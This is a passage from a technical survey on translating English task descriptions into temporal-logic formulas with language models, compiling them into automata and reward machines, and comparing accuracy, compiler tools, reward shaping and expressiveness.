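The best result for any model with this format was 72% correct, compared with 66% for a minimal prompt and 65% for a long prompt that explained the grammar and each operator's meaning. The gain may come from the models' familiarity with Python or from the explicit structure. Each constructor shows which part of the formula it applies to, so the model can't rely on precedence rules to set an operator's scope.

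### Well-formed but wrong

A formula is well-formed if a parser accepts it, and correct if it is equivalent to the intended one. Danso and colleagues measured both for seven models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to Gemini-2.5-Flash, on 306 sentences from a study of common LTL misunderstandings and 141 from textbooks. They gave the models the propositions. Averaged over all models and prompts, about half of the formulas were well-formed and 24% were correct. It isn't clear whether the 24% is a share of all formulas or only of the well-formed ones, because the paper also states that malformed formulas do not count towards accuracy.

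The most common serious error was to put a temporal operator in the wrong place. For the key task, such an error could look like this:

```
F(k & F d) & F(c & F d & G !a)
```

This formula contains the same operators and propositions as the correct one, but "never touch the alarm" is inside the second F, so the ban begins only when the agent picks up the card. The trace {a}, {k}, {c}, {d} satisfies the formula even though the agent touches the alarm at the first step. Models also sometimes swapped F and G. If F !a replaces G !a, a single step without the alarm satisfies that part of the formula.

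To check for such errors, Danso and colleagues used the model checker NuSMV to test whether the correct formula and the model's formula imply each other. Here the correct formula implies the wrong one, because an agent that never touches the alarm also doesn't touch it after picking up the card. The wrong formula doesn't imply the correct one, so it is too permissive. By this test, about 10% of the models' formulas were too permissive without also being too strict, and about 7% were the reverse. A parser would have accepted all of these. Checking two traces could also miss the error in this example, because the wrong formula correctly accepts {k}, {c}, {d} and rejects {k}, {d}.

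A smaller test with the newer Claude 4.5 used 56 sentences from the first set and 56 security requirements, such as rules about when a user has to log in again. Given the propositions, Claude got 46% to 54% of the sentences right, depending on the prompt, and 38% to 59% of the security requirements. But the percentages for the security requirements only fit a total of 32 requirements, so the researchers seem to have left out the other 24, presumably because the output was malformed or used other propositions. If those 24 count as failures, the best score falls from 59% to 34%.

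### Decoding restricted by a grammar

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token. Grammar-constrained decoding adds a parser that tracks the partial formula. Before each choice, the decoding program sets the score of every token that would violate the grammar to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero.

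After the model writes `F(k &`, the grammar allows a proposition, a negation, a temporal operator or an opening bracket next, but not a closing bracket or another `&`. Once the model has written a complete expression after the `&`, it can close the bracket. The output is always a well-formed formula unless it reaches a length limit first. The grammar doesn't affect the choice between F and G, because it allows both in the same places.

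GraFT applies the same restriction during training. Suppose the right token at some step is y, and z_v is the model's score for token v. Ordinary training tries to reduce the loss

−log( exp(z_y) / Σ exp(z_v) ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, about 32,000 tokens for T5. GraFT sums only over the tokens that the grammar permits at that step, of which there are between 1 and 20. The sum has fewer positive terms, so the loss can never be larger than before. Impossible tokens also no longer affect the updates, and training concentrates on telling the possible ones apart. A lower loss on an easier choice doesn't prove that the model learns more, but the accuracy results point the same way. With 500 training sentences, GraFT translated 97.7%, 91.5% and 85.0% of 1,000 test sentences correctly on three datasets. The best versions of NL2TL reached 93.0%, 83.8% and 83.7%.

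### Retrieving similar examples

A fixed set of examples may have little in common with the sentence being translated. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) instead selects examples for each new sentence from 137 stored pairs of lifted sentences and formulas. It computes a vector that represents the new sentence's meaning and adds the pairs whose sentences have the most similar vectors to the prompt. It also restricts decoding with a grammar and returns any parser errors to the model.

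They tested the parts separately on 70 sentences with small open-weight models. Each table cell gives the percentage of formulas that were well-formed, then the percentage that were correct.

| Setup | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-Nemo-12B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 95.7 / 68.5 | 51.4 / 31.4 | 10.0 / 7.1 |
| Grammar written in the prompt | 57.1 / 34.2 | 17.1 / 5.7 | 5.7 / 1.4 |
| Grammar in the prompt, restricted decoding | 97.1 / 50.0 | 85.7 / 27.1 | 15.7 / 5.7 |
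| The same, with retrieved examples | 95.7 / 75.7 | 92.8 / 67.1 | 87.1 / 38.5 |
| Restricted decoding, retrieved examples and parser feedback, no grammar in the prompt | 97.1 / 78.6 | 92.8 / 64.2 | 78.5 / 40.0 |

Mistral-Nemo is the clearest example of a model writing more well-formed formulas without writing more correct ones. With the grammar in the prompt and restricted decoding, it wrote far more well-formed formulas than it did alone, but slightly fewer correct ones. Adding retrieved examples then more than doubled its share of correct formulas. Putting the grammar in the prompt made all three models worse. Restricted decoding was not tested without the grammar in the prompt, so its separate effect is unknown.

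Retrieval works best when the store contains a near-copy of the new sentence. Andresel and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-14B on the 36 difficult sentences from nl2spec, 15 of which had the same structure as a stored example. The model translated 75% of the sentences correctly with the matching examples in the store and 50% without them, although at least 97% of its formulas were well-formed in both cases.

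A stored example can also affect how the model interprets an ambiguous sentence. "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually" could apply when both a and b are false or when at least one is. The model followed the formula in the retrieved example, and its translation changed when the researchers changed that formula. Someone who wants early visits to the door to count as failures could therefore store an example that pairs a "then" sentence with an "until" formula. That interpretation would then apply to later tasks with similar wording, even where it is wrong.

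### Questions with fixed answers

Schön and colleagues translate sentences with a 421-million-parameter classifier instead of generating text. For each sentence, the classifier chooses answers from a list to questions such as "Does the agent have to visit something?", "How many such visits are there?" and "Which places are involved?" A fixed program then turns the answers into a formula.

Each pattern in the list has its own formula. "Visit" gives F p, or F(p ∧ F q) for two places in sequence. "Avoid" gives G ¬p, and "avoid until" gives ¬p U q. The program joins the patterns that it finds with "and". This is enough for both readings of the key task:

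- If early visits don't count, the formula consists of two visits, "key, then door" and "card, then door", and one "avoid" for the alarm.
- If an early visit is a failure, it consists of "avoid the door until the key", "avoid the door until the card", one visit to the door, and one "avoid" for the alarm.

The classifier answers all the questions in a single pass, and every combination of answers produces a well-formed formula. But it can't produce a formula outside its list of patterns, so its accuracy is at most the share of intended formulas that the list covers. In one dataset of robot commands, eight patterns covered 674 of 678 formulas, or 99.4%. The researchers designed the list after looking at those formulas, so coverage could be lower for a new kind of task.

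For formulas with deeper nesting, a second version builds the formula from the outside in. At each open position it asks which symbol belongs there, and the choices are the operators and the propositions in the sentence. Each pass fills one level. For the first reading of the key task, six passes are enough:

1. ∧
2. ∧ and G
3. F, F and ¬
4. ∧, ∧ and a
5. k, F, c and F
6. d and d

The operators F, G and ¬ each open one new position, ∧ opens two, and a proposition opens none. A wrong choice near the top affects everything below it. For example, if the model chose F at the first step, the ban on the alarm would fall within the scope of F.

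Schön and colleagues compared their translators with five small language models trained on the same data and two large models that they only prompted. They again used Spot to check for equivalence. The first test consists of commands for a robot that visits places and handles objects. The second consists of nested formulas over five coloured regions, and none of these formulas has the same structure as a training formula. The third consists of commands for a rover in a mine.

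| Test | Sentences | Classifier | Best small language model | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot commands | 678 | 80.0% | 80.1% | 88.5% | 91.0% |
| New nested formulas | 1,992 | 66.3% | 52.2% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Mine rover | 599 | 95.4% | 83.6% | 96.2% | 97.2% |

The large models did best on all three tests, although each was run only once and GPT-6 Astra used a low reasoning setting. The classifier's main advantage is cost, since it can run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. This matters for a robot that receives new commands while it works. Someone training an agent needs one formula per task, before training starts, so they can usually afford a larger model.

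### Why scores differ so much between tests

The scores above differ widely, only partly because the models differ. Claude Opus 5.5 alone ranged from 74% to 97% in the three tests by Schön and colleagues. A translator does much better if it has already seen formulas with the same structure. Cleanup World, one of the three datasets in the GraFT paper, has 2,130 sentences but only 39 different formulas, so a model trained on part of it can see nearly all of them. With 2,000 training sentences, GraFT scored over 99% on all three datasets. When it was trained on two and tested on the third, it scored between 21% and 63%. The new domain can't be the whole reason for the drop, because these versions also scored only 48% to 73% on the datasets they were trained on. The paper doesn't explain those lower scores.

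Bayat and colleagues make a similar criticism of VLTL-Bench, whose thousands of sentences share 43 templates. They tested general-purpose models on its 42 distinct formulas. Claude Opus 4.7 got 69% right without examples and 76% with them. The T5 model that scored 100% had apparently trained on sentences from the same templates.

Accuracy also depends on the formula's complexity. To cover a wide range of complexity, Bayat and colleagues generated 897 random formulas, turned them into stilted English with fixed rules, and had language models paraphrase the results. The largest formulas had 80 symbols, compared with 15 for the key task. Accuracy fell as formulas got longer and more deeply nested, but it fell most strongly as the size of the smallest automaton Spot could find for the formula increased. With the other measures held fixed, the odds of a correct translation were less than half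 as high when the automaton was one standard deviation larger. The length of the English sentence made little difference. Models therefore tend to fail on tasks that would also need a large automaton if the model wrote it directly.

Errors in the tests also affect the scores. When all five models failed on a paraphrase, Bayat and colleagues inspected it and corrected it if necessary. They rewrote 29% of the paraphrases, and average accuracy rose by about ten points. Because they checked only paraphrases that every model had failed on, the corrections could hardly have lowered the scores, and other faulty paraphrases may remain.

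The evidence is mixed on whether real requirements, which nobody wrote with a formula in mind, are the hardest to translate. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models each translate 15 requirements from real software documents five times, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. On average, about three quarters were correct, and GPT-5.2 did best with 83%. That is better than newer models did on the random formulas. But the requirements need much simpler formulas, the models could name their own propositions, and the judges accepted any reasonable interpretation. With only 15 requirements, whether all the models can translate a single one changes the average by almost seven points.

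Only two of the 450 formulas had an error in syntax. Much more often, the formula left out part of the requirement (32 cases), used a badly worded proposition (29) or could be true when the requirement was violated (23). Two requirements caused trouble for most of the models. One of them permits a manual override except under two special conditions, e and h. GPT-5-mini wrote

```
G((a & !e & !h) -> X p)
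```

where a means that the automatic mode is active and p that the override is permitted. The formula requires the override to be permitted at the next step when neither condition holds, but it places no restriction on what happens when one of them does. A system that always permits the override satisfies it. To express the prohibition, the formula would need a part such as G((e | h) -> !p). The same error could occur in the key task if someone asked that the agent enter the door only with both items. A formula that sends the agent to the door once it has them does nothing to keep it away before that.

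The sources support part of the common view. They show that high scores on short templated sentences come largely from simple formulas and from training on the same structures, but not that real wording is itself a major difficulty.

### Tests that resemble tasks for an agent

Most of these sentences don't describe tasks that anyone would give a reinforcement learning agent. The sets from LTLGuard, Newcomb and Ochoa, and Danso and colleagues mainly contain rules for systems that run indefinitely, such as "every request is eventually granted". VLTL-Bench includes sentences about robots and warehouses, but one of them requires the robot to always be delivering a bench, waiting, or searching for a wine glass. Bayat and colleagues also turned some of their random formulas, which few people would want a robot to follow, into instructions for a robot that moves between coloured regions. Claude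 Opus 4.7 translated 48% of these instructions correctly.

Cleanup World and a similar dataset, GLTL, come closer, with commands such as going to the blue room and then the green one. But their tasks are very simple, with one kind of action and four propositions, according to English, Walker and colleagues. The robot commands and mine-rover commands tested by Schön and colleagues best match the key task. They combine sequences of visits with things to avoid, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91% and 97% on them. The rover commands are an especially favourable case, because a program generated them from eleven families of patterns and a language model then paraphrased them.

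All of these tests use LTL over infinite traces, and some of their formulas have a different meaning for a task that ends. For example, G F p, the rover's pattern for patrolling a place, requires only that p hold at the last step of a finite trace.

The reference formulas in the tests also determine whether early visits are allowed. In the mine rover test, the formula for visits in a given order has the form F(p ∧ F q), which permits a visit to q before p. A model that rules out the early visit gets no credit, even if the wording of the command permits that reading. Andresel and colleagues measured how much such choices can affect scores. On the 36 difficult sentences, without the overlapping examples, their system scored 50% when only the expert's reading counted as correct and 64% when other plausible readings also counted.

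## How a formula is compiled into a reward machine

A compiler turns a formula into an automaton by applying fixed rules the same way every time, unlike a language model attempting the same translation. One method, formula progression, is simple enough to do by hand.

### Rewriting the formula after each step

*Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026) describes progression as rewriting a formula into what remains to be satisfied after part of the trace has happened. For a single label σ, the rules are as follows, where φ′ stands for φ after progression:

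- A proposition becomes true if σ contains it, and false otherwise.
- ¬, ∧ and ∨ stay in place, and the rules apply to their parts.
- X φ becomes φ.
- F φ becomes φ′ ∨ F φ.
- G φ becomes φ′ ∧ G φ.
- φ U ψ becomes ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)).

The rule for F has two alternatives because the agent can satisfy φ starting from this step or satisfy F φ later. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) build an automaton from rules like these in *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces*. The original formula is the initial state. The program progresses it through every possible label, makes each new remainder a state, and repeats this for the new states until no more appear.

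Take the reading of the key task in which an early visit to the door doesn't count:

F(k ∧ F d) ∧ F(c ∧ F d) ∧ G ¬a

Suppose the first label is {k}. In the first part, k becomes true and F d remains F d, so the part as a whole becomes F d ∨ F(k ∧ F d). The second part doesn't change, because c is false. The third doesn't change either, because ¬a is true. The remainder is

(F d ∨ F(k ∧ F d)) ∧ F(c ∧ F d) ∧ G ¬a

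This formula can be shortened. F(k ∧ F d) implies F d, so the bracket is equivalent to F d. F(c ∧ F d) also implies F d, so the bracket is redundant. The remaining formula, F(c ∧ F d) ∧ G ¬a, is the state *key*. It requires getting the card, being at the door then or later, and never touching the alarm.

Going through the other labels in the same way gives six remainders.

| State | What remains to be satisfied |
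|---|---|
| nothing | F(k ∧ F d) ∧ F(c ∧ F d) ∧ G ¬a |
| key | F(c ∧ F d) ∧ G ¬a |
| card | F(k ∧ F d) ∧ G ¬a |
| both | F d ∧ G ¬a |
| done | G ¬a |
| failed | false |

The same rules give the transitions already listed for this reading. For example, in the state *nothing*, the label {d} changes none of the formula's three parts, so the agent stays there. Any label that contains the proposition a makes G ¬a false, which makes the whole formula false.

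The other reading treats an early visit as a failure, so the formula contains ¬d U k. On the label {d}, k and ¬d are both false, so ¬d U k becomes false and the attempt fails immediately.

The program also has to mark where a trace may end. *Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool* (Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this with one extra bit on each transition. If a formula has no X, the program can compute the bit from the remainder by counting every outstanding F or U as false and every outstanding G as true. Of the six remainders, only G ¬a comes out true, so *done* is the only accepting state. If a formula has X, the remainder may not determine the bit. For example, after a first step without the alarm, G ¬a and X G ¬a both leave G ¬a, but only the original formula G ¬a allows the trace to end there, because X requires another step.

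### Merging remainders

The shortening above used facts about the meaning of F, such as that F(k ∧ F d) implies F d. Xiao and Duret-Lutz and their colleagues use a test that takes less computation. It treats each temporal subformula as a Boolean variable and merges two remainders if they are equivalent as Boolean formulas. There are only finitely many Boolean combinations of the subformulas up to this equivalence, so the process always ends. In the worst case, the number of states is doubly exponential in the size of the formula.

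This test can't detect that F(k ∧ F d) implies F d, so on the key task it leaves ten remainders instead of six: two versions of *key*, two of *card*, three of *both*, and one of each of the other three.

Minimisation removes the duplicates. It starts with two groups, the accepting states and the rest, and splits a group whenever some label takes two of its members to different groups. Here the first group contains only *done*, and the second contains the other nine remainders. As long as the agent doesn't touch the alarm, reaching *done* in one step requires k, c and d together from *nothing*, c and d from either version of *key*, k and d from either version of *card*, and only d from any of the three versions of *both*. No label leads from *failed* to *done*. The nine therefore split into five groups, and no label splits them further, so the minimal automaton has six states. The formula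 for the other reading gives six remainders before minimisation.

### The usual pipeline and its tools

Alechina and Logan describe a more traditional method that first translates the formula into a nondeterministic automaton (NFA). An NFA can have several next states for the same label, and it accepts a trace if at least one series of choices ends in an accepting state. For F(k ∧ F d), the NFA can stay in its initial state on any label. On a label with k, it can also match this pickup to the k in the formula and move to a state that waits for the door.

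A reward machine needs a single next state, so the compiler then determinises the NFA. Each state of the resulting DFA is the set of states the NFA could be in at that point. After the key, for example, the set contains both the initial state and the one waiting for the door. Finally, the compiler minimises the DFA. Determinisation can make an automaton much larger, but *Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications* (2019) cites evidence that minimal DFAs for LTLf formulas tend to be orders of magnitude smaller than the NFAs that standard constructions produce.

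Several tools hide these steps from the user:

- MONA compiles logical formulas about positions in a trace, so F d has to be rewritten as "there is a position where d holds". whitemech's *LTLf2DFA*, a Python package, does this rewriting, calls MONA and returns a minimal DFA.
- Lisa and Lydia split the formula, build and minimise a small DFA for each piece, and combine the results. Lisa splits only at the outermost "and", while Lydia and its successor LydiaSyft split at every operator.
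- Spot now has its own LTLf compiler, confusingly also named ltlf2dfa, which uses the direct translation by Duret-Lutz and colleagues. *Teaching LTL and ω-automata with Spot* (2026) lists this support as recent.

Older comparisons of these tools are out of date. *Symbolic LTLf Synthesis* (Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues, 2017) tested MONA and Spot on 4,500 random formulas, each joining up to ten conditions with "and". Spot could not handle more than four conditions within two minutes, and MONA did much better. But at that time Spot could only compile LTLf by first translating it into LTL over infinite traces.

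The direct translation avoids that detour. It also stores the transitions out of each state as a decision diagram, which tests one proposition at a time instead of going through the labels one by one. For *both*, two tests cover all 16 labels. The first is whether a holds, and if it does, the next state is *failed*. If not, the second test is whether d holds, and the next state is *done* if it does and *both* if it doesn't.

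A missing transition can change meaning when the output is converted into a reward machine. According to the documentation of Spot's *ltlf2dfa*, the usual printed form leaves out transitions to the rejecting state. In the tuple format that Li and colleagues used for the direct route, a missing transition means that the machine stays in its current state. If a conversion script copied Spot's transitions into that format unchanged, touching the alarm would leave the machine in its current state instead of sending it to the rejecting state.

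### From acceptance to reward

A DFA only accepts or rejects, so someone still has to decide how much reward to give and when. The simplest rule, used for the key task so far, is to give a single reward on reaching *done*.

*LTL and Beyond* has a more general rule. The designer writes a list of pairs (r₁ : φ₁), …, (rₙ : φₙ). After every step, the agent receives rᵢ for each formula φᵢ that the trace so far satisfies. The compiler turns each formula into its own DFA, with transition function δᵢ and accepting states Fᵢ, and takes their cross-product, as Parac and Ardon do with their separate machines. In state q = (q₁, …, qₙ), the reward for label σ is

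ρ(q, σ) = Σ rᵢ · 1[δᵢ(qᵢ, σ) ∈ Fᵢ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Camacho and colleagues prove that this machine pays exactly the rewards on the list. It has at most as many states as the sizes of the DFAs multiplied together.

With two pairs, the alarm in the key task could cost half a point instead of ending the attempt:

- (1 : F(k ∧ F d) ∧ F(c ∧ F d))
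- (−0.5 : F(a ∧ *final*))

Here *final* abbreviates ¬X true, which holds only at the last step of a trace. The second formula is therefore true whenever the latest label contains *a*. The first DFA has five states and the second has two, so the product has up to ten. Five would be enough, because a reward machine can check the current label for *a* instead of storing it in its state.

The general rule can also pay more than once. After the agent has completed the key task, the trace so far still satisfies the formula, so every further step without the alarm earns another 1. Ending the episode at *done* prevents this. Camacho and colleagues instead add a clause to the formula for their coffee task:

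G(coffee → G(office ↔ *final*))

Once the agent has the coffee, it may be at the office only at the last step. If the trace continues after that, the formula is false and the agent gets no second reward. The key task would need two such clauses, G(k → G(c → G(d → *final*))) and the same clause with k and c swapped.

### Shaping rewards

A single reward at the end of a long task is hard to find by trial and error. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way. It assigns a number Φ(q), called a potential, to each state of the machine and replaces the reward r for moving from q to q′ with

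r′ = r + γΦ(q′) − Φ(q)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that adding such terms doesn't change which policies are optimal.

*LTL and Beyond* computes the potentials from the reward machine alone. It treats the machine as a small decision problem in which the agent can choose any label. All values v(q) start at 0, and the algorithm repeatedly sets v(q) to the largest value of ρ(q, σ) + γv(δ(q, σ)) over all labels σ, until the values stop changing. The potential is Φ(q) = −v(q).

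In the key task, the label {k, c, d} leads from *nothing* straight to *done*, so *nothing*, *key*, *card* and *both* all have a value of 1. The potentials then contain no information about progress, because these values depend on a label that may never occur. If the designer rules out labels with more than one of k, c and d, the values with γ = 0.9 become 1 for *both*, 0.9 for *key* and *card*, and 0.81 for *nothing*.

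Oddly, the minus sign in Φ also rewards the agent for waiting or touching the alarm in *nothing*. Waiting now earns 0.9 × (−0.81) + 0.81 = 0.081 and touching the alarm earns 0.81, while picking up the key earns 0. Camacho and colleagues notice the same effect in their coffee example, where the agent gets a positive reward for stepping on a decoration, and point out that the agent can earn nothing afterwards. The optimal policy doesn't change, because the discounted shaping rewards add up to 0.81 in every episode that ends in *done* or *failed*. But with the opposite sign, waiting would earn −0.081 and touching the alarm would earn −0.81, which seems better suited to encouraging progress. The paper doesn't compare the two signs.

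In its experiments, shaping sped up learning in two grid worlds but didn't help in a third environment with moving balls, the only one where the agent used a neural network. The reward machines came from the 2018 paper by Toro Icarte and colleagues, so the experiments tested shaping and not compilation. Shaping needs only the finished machine, so it works just as well for one that a language model has written directly.

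### What the compiler guarantees

Xiao and colleagues prove that their automaton accepts a finite trace exactly when the trace satisfies the formula. The proof relies on the fact about progression that a trace of two or more steps satisfies φ exactly when the trace without its first step satisfies the remainder of φ. Applying this fact repeatedly reduces the trace to its last label, and the automaton accepts if that label, taken as a one-step trace, satisfies the current remainder. Duret-Lutz and colleagues prove the same for their translation.

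These theorems are about the formula that goes in. They don't show that the formula matches what the person wanted, or that the labelling function reports the right propositions. Recall the misplaced bracket that put the ban on the alarm inside the second F:

F(k ∧ F d) ∧ F(c ∧ F d ∧ G ¬a)

Both parts begin with F, and progression always keeps F φ as one alternative, so no label can make the remainder false. The compiled automaton therefore has no *failed* state. An agent that sets off the alarm can pick up the card again and carry on. The formula allows this, so the compiler reports no error.

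### Formulas compiled for the wrong kind of trace

Spot's older translator, ltl2tgba, assumes endless traces. It can produce a Büchi automaton, which accepts an endless trace if the run passes through accepting states infinitely often. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (2026) describes an improved version of the translator in Spot 2.15. This version is guaranteed to produce the smallest deterministic automaton for a class of formulas that includes the one for the key task.

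Reading this translator's output as a DFA gives the right result for the key task. A run visits *done* infinitely often exactly when it reaches that state and never leaves, so *done* is the accepting state under either reading. A user who tests the pipeline on such a formula won't notice the mistake.

In a formula that refers to the end of the trace, *final* is always false if the trace is endless, because there is no last step. The clause that Camacho and colleagues add to the coffee task then forbids the agent from ever being at the office once it has the coffee. This contradicts the rest of the formula, so the automaton accepts nothing and the agent never receives a reward.

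Other errors are less obvious. The formula G(k → X d) requires the agent to be at the door one step after every key pickup. An automaton for this formula over infinite traces can mark every state as accepting except the one reached when the rule is broken. If that automaton is read as a DFA, it accepts the one-step trace {k}, which violates the formula under LTLf because the required next step is missing.

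Spot's documentation page *Working with LTL formulas with finite semantics* shows how to safely use a translator designed for endless traces on finite ones. The method adds a proposition *alive*, which is true during the real trace and false forever after, and rewrites the formula so that everything has to happen while *alive* holds. For example, F d becomes F(*alive* ∧ d). After translation, the tool removes *alive* and marks as accepting every state from which the trace could have ended. The page also notes errors in two published versions of the rewriting. De Giacomo and Vardi's version has a typo in the rule for "until", and a later paper corrects it but omits the requirement that *alive* hold at the start.

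Notation can cause errors even with the right kind of trace. In Spot, X is the weak next, which is always true at the last step, and the strong next is written X[!]. Research papers on LTLf usually use X for the strong next, so Faella (2023) reported Spot's behavior on its mailing list as an apparent translation error. A language model trained on those papers could easily use X the same way. For "get the key, then reach the door at a later step", it might write F(k ∧ X F d). In Spot, the one-step trace {k} satisfies this formula, so an agent would earn its reward for picking up the key without ever going to the door.

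### Episodes that end too early

The designer must decide whether the episode ends as soon as the automaton accepts. Wells, Kavraki and colleagues (2020), in *LTLf Synthesis on Probabilistic Systems*, count a run as successful if any prefix of it satisfies the formula, as though the agent could declare the task complete at that point. The reward machine for the key task follows the same convention by ignoring any alarm after *done*, which is correct only if the task ends at the door.

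Ending the episode at the first accepting state fails badly for formulas without a goal. One task in *LTL and Beyond* is to always avoid zombies, written G ¬near_zombie. A single step with no zombie nearby satisfies this formula, so the agent would collect its reward after one step and learn almost nothing about zombies. Similarly, a trace satisfies "every request is eventually granted" until someone makes a request.

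It is safe to stop in an accepting state if no later label can lead out of acceptance, which is certain when the remainder is "true". *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 system, LTL2Action, that progresses the formula during the episode without building the automaton first. It gives a reward only when the remainder becomes "true", and that reward is 1. On the key task it would never give a reward, because the remainder at *done* is G ¬a.

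If the ban on the alarm should end with the task, the formula can express this directly:

(¬a U (k ∧ (¬a U (c ∧ (¬a U (d ∧ ¬a)))))) ∨ (¬a U (c ∧ (¬a U (k ∧ (¬a U (d ∧ ¬a))))))

The remainder at *done* is now "true", so the formula works with LTL2Action's rule and with either kind of trace. If the ban should continue after the door, the episode has to continue too, and the reward should come at the last step if the automaton is in an accepting state then. This requires the environment to signal the last step, and the agent waits longer for its reward.

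## What each notation can express, and at what length

The key task takes one line as a formula and thirteen lines as a list of tuples. For some tasks the difference is much larger, and for others the list is shorter. Some tasks that LTLf cannot express take only two lines as a list.

### Places in any order

Suppose an agent has to visit n places. If any order is allowed, the formula is F p₁ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ. If the order is fixed, the formula is F(p₁ ∧ F(p₂ ∧ … F pₙ)), which has the same symbols in a different arrangement. The smallest DFA for the fixed order needs only n + 1 states, because the state only has to record how many places the agent has visited. If any order is allowed, the state has to record which places the agent has visited, so the smallest DFA needs 2ⁿ states, one for each subset.

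| Places | Symbols in either formula | States, fixed order | States, any order | Arrows, fixed order | Arrows, any order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 11 | 5 | 16 | 4 | 32 |
| 6 | 17 | 7 | 64 | 6 | 192 |
| 10 | 29 | 11 | 1,024 | 10 | 5,120 |

The arrow counts leave out self-loops and assume that the agent is never at two places at once.

No automaton can do this with fewer states. *On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis* (Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues, 2020) explains that two states of a minimal DFA never accept exactly the same continuations. Suppose a DFA used one state both for "has visited the bank and the museum" and for "has visited the bank and the park". If the agent now visits everything except the bank and the museum, it has finished in the first case but still has to visit the museum in the second. The DFA would have to both accept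 and reject the same continuation from the same state. Any two different subsets lead to the same contradiction, because one contains a place that the other lacks. The argument also holds for reward machines, since the reward is due in only one of the two cases.

Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, call writing such a machine tedious and error-prone. Gemma-4-31B's failure to write a single machine for some either-order tasks is consistent with this. They propose a shorter notation with a variable that counts the remaining items. In their example, an agent delivers boxes to a station one at a time, and the machine needs two states before completion, however many boxes there are. But a program has to unfold this machine into an ordinary one before the agent can learn from it, and the unfolded machine is exponentially large again.

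The formula saves writing, but the agent still trains with 2ⁿ machine states and may have to explore up to n! orders of visiting the n places to find the best one. Writing the automaton directly can save writing too. With the decomposed prompt that Parac and Ardon used, a model could write a separate two-state machine for each place, n lines in all, and a program could then compute their cross-product. The formula is short here because it can join requirements with "and", which a single list of transitions cannot do.

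Adding some order makes the formula longer and the automaton smaller. The Logic task of Li and colleagues has six objects, so it would need 64 states if the agent could visit them freely. Its rules about the order of the colours reduce this to 10. The formula grows from 29 symbols to 37:

```
(!blue U (red & triangle)) & (!blue U (red & circle)) &
(!green U (blue & triangle)) & (!green U (blue & circle)) &
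F(green & triangle) & F(green & circle)
```

### The worst case and ordinary tasks

A DFA can be doubly exponential in the formula's length, even after minimisation. For example, an agent might pass a series of signs, each showing an n-bit code one bit per step, and then reach a keypad that shows a final code the same way. It succeeds if the final code was on one of the signs. A formula can compare two codes bit by bit, so its length grows no faster than n². The DFA has to record the set of codes seen so far. There are 2ⁿ codes and so 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets, which is more than four billion for five bits. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (2026) proves that formulas whose length grows only linearly with n can reach this bound, although the result is for infinite traces encoded as finite strings.

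Few people set such tasks. Alechina and Logan list 20 tasks that Toro Icarte and colleagues used to test reward machines, ten in a Minecraft-like grid and ten in a world of moving coloured balls. The largest automaton is for touching red then green, blue then cyan, and magenta then yellow. The agent can interleave the three pairs, and each pair has three stages, so the automaton has 3³ = 27 states. The formula for the same task has 17 symbols.

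*DeepDFA* also describes these automata as often quite small in practice, and Zhu and colleagues found indirect evidence for this. If every trace is read backwards, the smallest DFA for an LTLf formula is at most singly exponential in the formula's length, so reversal should shrink the automata a great deal if doubly exponential ones were common. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the reversed DFA was often about as large as the original or larger. However, their formulas came from program synthesis, not from tasks for learning agents.

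Pure-past temporal logic, whose operators look back from the current step instead of forward, offers a better guarantee on DFA size, which *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) gives as a singly exponential bound. The logic can express exactly the same sets of traces as LTLf, but translating a formula from either logic to the other can make it exponentially longer.

### Different rewards at each stage

The formulas so far describe tasks with one reward at the end. The comparison changes if each stage has its own reward. Suppose an agent visits ten places in a fixed order and earns a different amount at each. The direct route takes ten tuples, such as (3, 4, p₃, 0.5) for the third place. The formula route needs ten of the reward-and-formula pairs from *LTL and Beyond*. The third formula has to be true only at the step when the agent completes the third stage:

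¬p₁ U (p₁ ∧ X(¬p₂ U (p₂ ∧ X(¬p₃ U (p₃ ∧ *final*)))))

The tenth formula repeats this pattern ten levels deep. If *final* counts as one symbol, the ten formulas have 330 symbols in total, most of which restate earlier stages. A cleverer encoding might be shorter, but the difficulty is general. Boker, Lehtinen and Sickert (2022), in *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic*, point out that an automaton's current state depends on the past, while a formula has no state and its truth depends on the future. A formula about the tenth stage therefore has to describe how the agent gets there, whereas the automaton needs only the state number.

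*Specifying Robustness* (2013) outlines a method for translating a DFA into an LTL formula, provided LTL can express it. For a DFA with n states and m possible labels, the formula's length is at most m·2^(2^O(n ln n)). This is an upper limit for one method and doesn't show that any real task needs such a long formula. Boker and colleagues prove that when there is only one possible label, the formula's length only has to grow in proportion to the number of states.

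Penalties for lost progress also depend on the stage. For example, the DoorKey machine in *ARM-FM* penalises dropping the key only until the door is open. The automaton needs just one arrow back to the start for this. Written as a pair of reward and formula, the penalty is (−0.2 : ¬open U (drop ∧ ¬open ∧ *final*)), which must include the condition that the door has never been open.

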